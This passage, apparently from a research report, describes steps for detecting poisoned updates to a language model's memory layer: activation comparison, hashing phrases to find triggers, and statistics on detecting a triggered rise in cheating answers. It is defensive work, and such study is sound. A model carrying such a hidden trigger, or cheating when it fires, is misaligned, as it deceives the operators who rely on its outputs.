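For the fourth step, an operator can also compare the model's hidden states before and after the change. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations enough for simple tools to reveal the subject. In a memory layer, the comparison has to use texts that make the model read the changed slots. If no text in a large collection does this for a changed slot, that is suspicious, since the slot may respond only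 to a trigger that the collection lacks. In a table addressed by words, hashing a long list of phrases may reveal the trigger.

The fifth step is the hardest because nobody can try every possible trigger. The log narrows the search, since an operator can look for features that set one source's texts apart, such as a name, a layout or a standing instruction, and add them to unrelated questions. In the experiment with cheating examples, a tester would need about 105 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4.3% to 15.7%. With an instruction that only resembled the real trigger, the rate rose from 5.0% to 9.5%, which would take about 520 answers from each to detect with the same probability. Without any such instruction, the difference was too small to notice.

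Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing the features that identify a source before mixing its texts with those from other sources, but did not test this. An operator should also test the model after several updates have accumulated, because each update may look harmless on its own.

If the tests expose a false update, the operator can use the log to find every other update from the same source and examine them together. The operator can then block the source and withdraw the harmful updates by replaying the rest.
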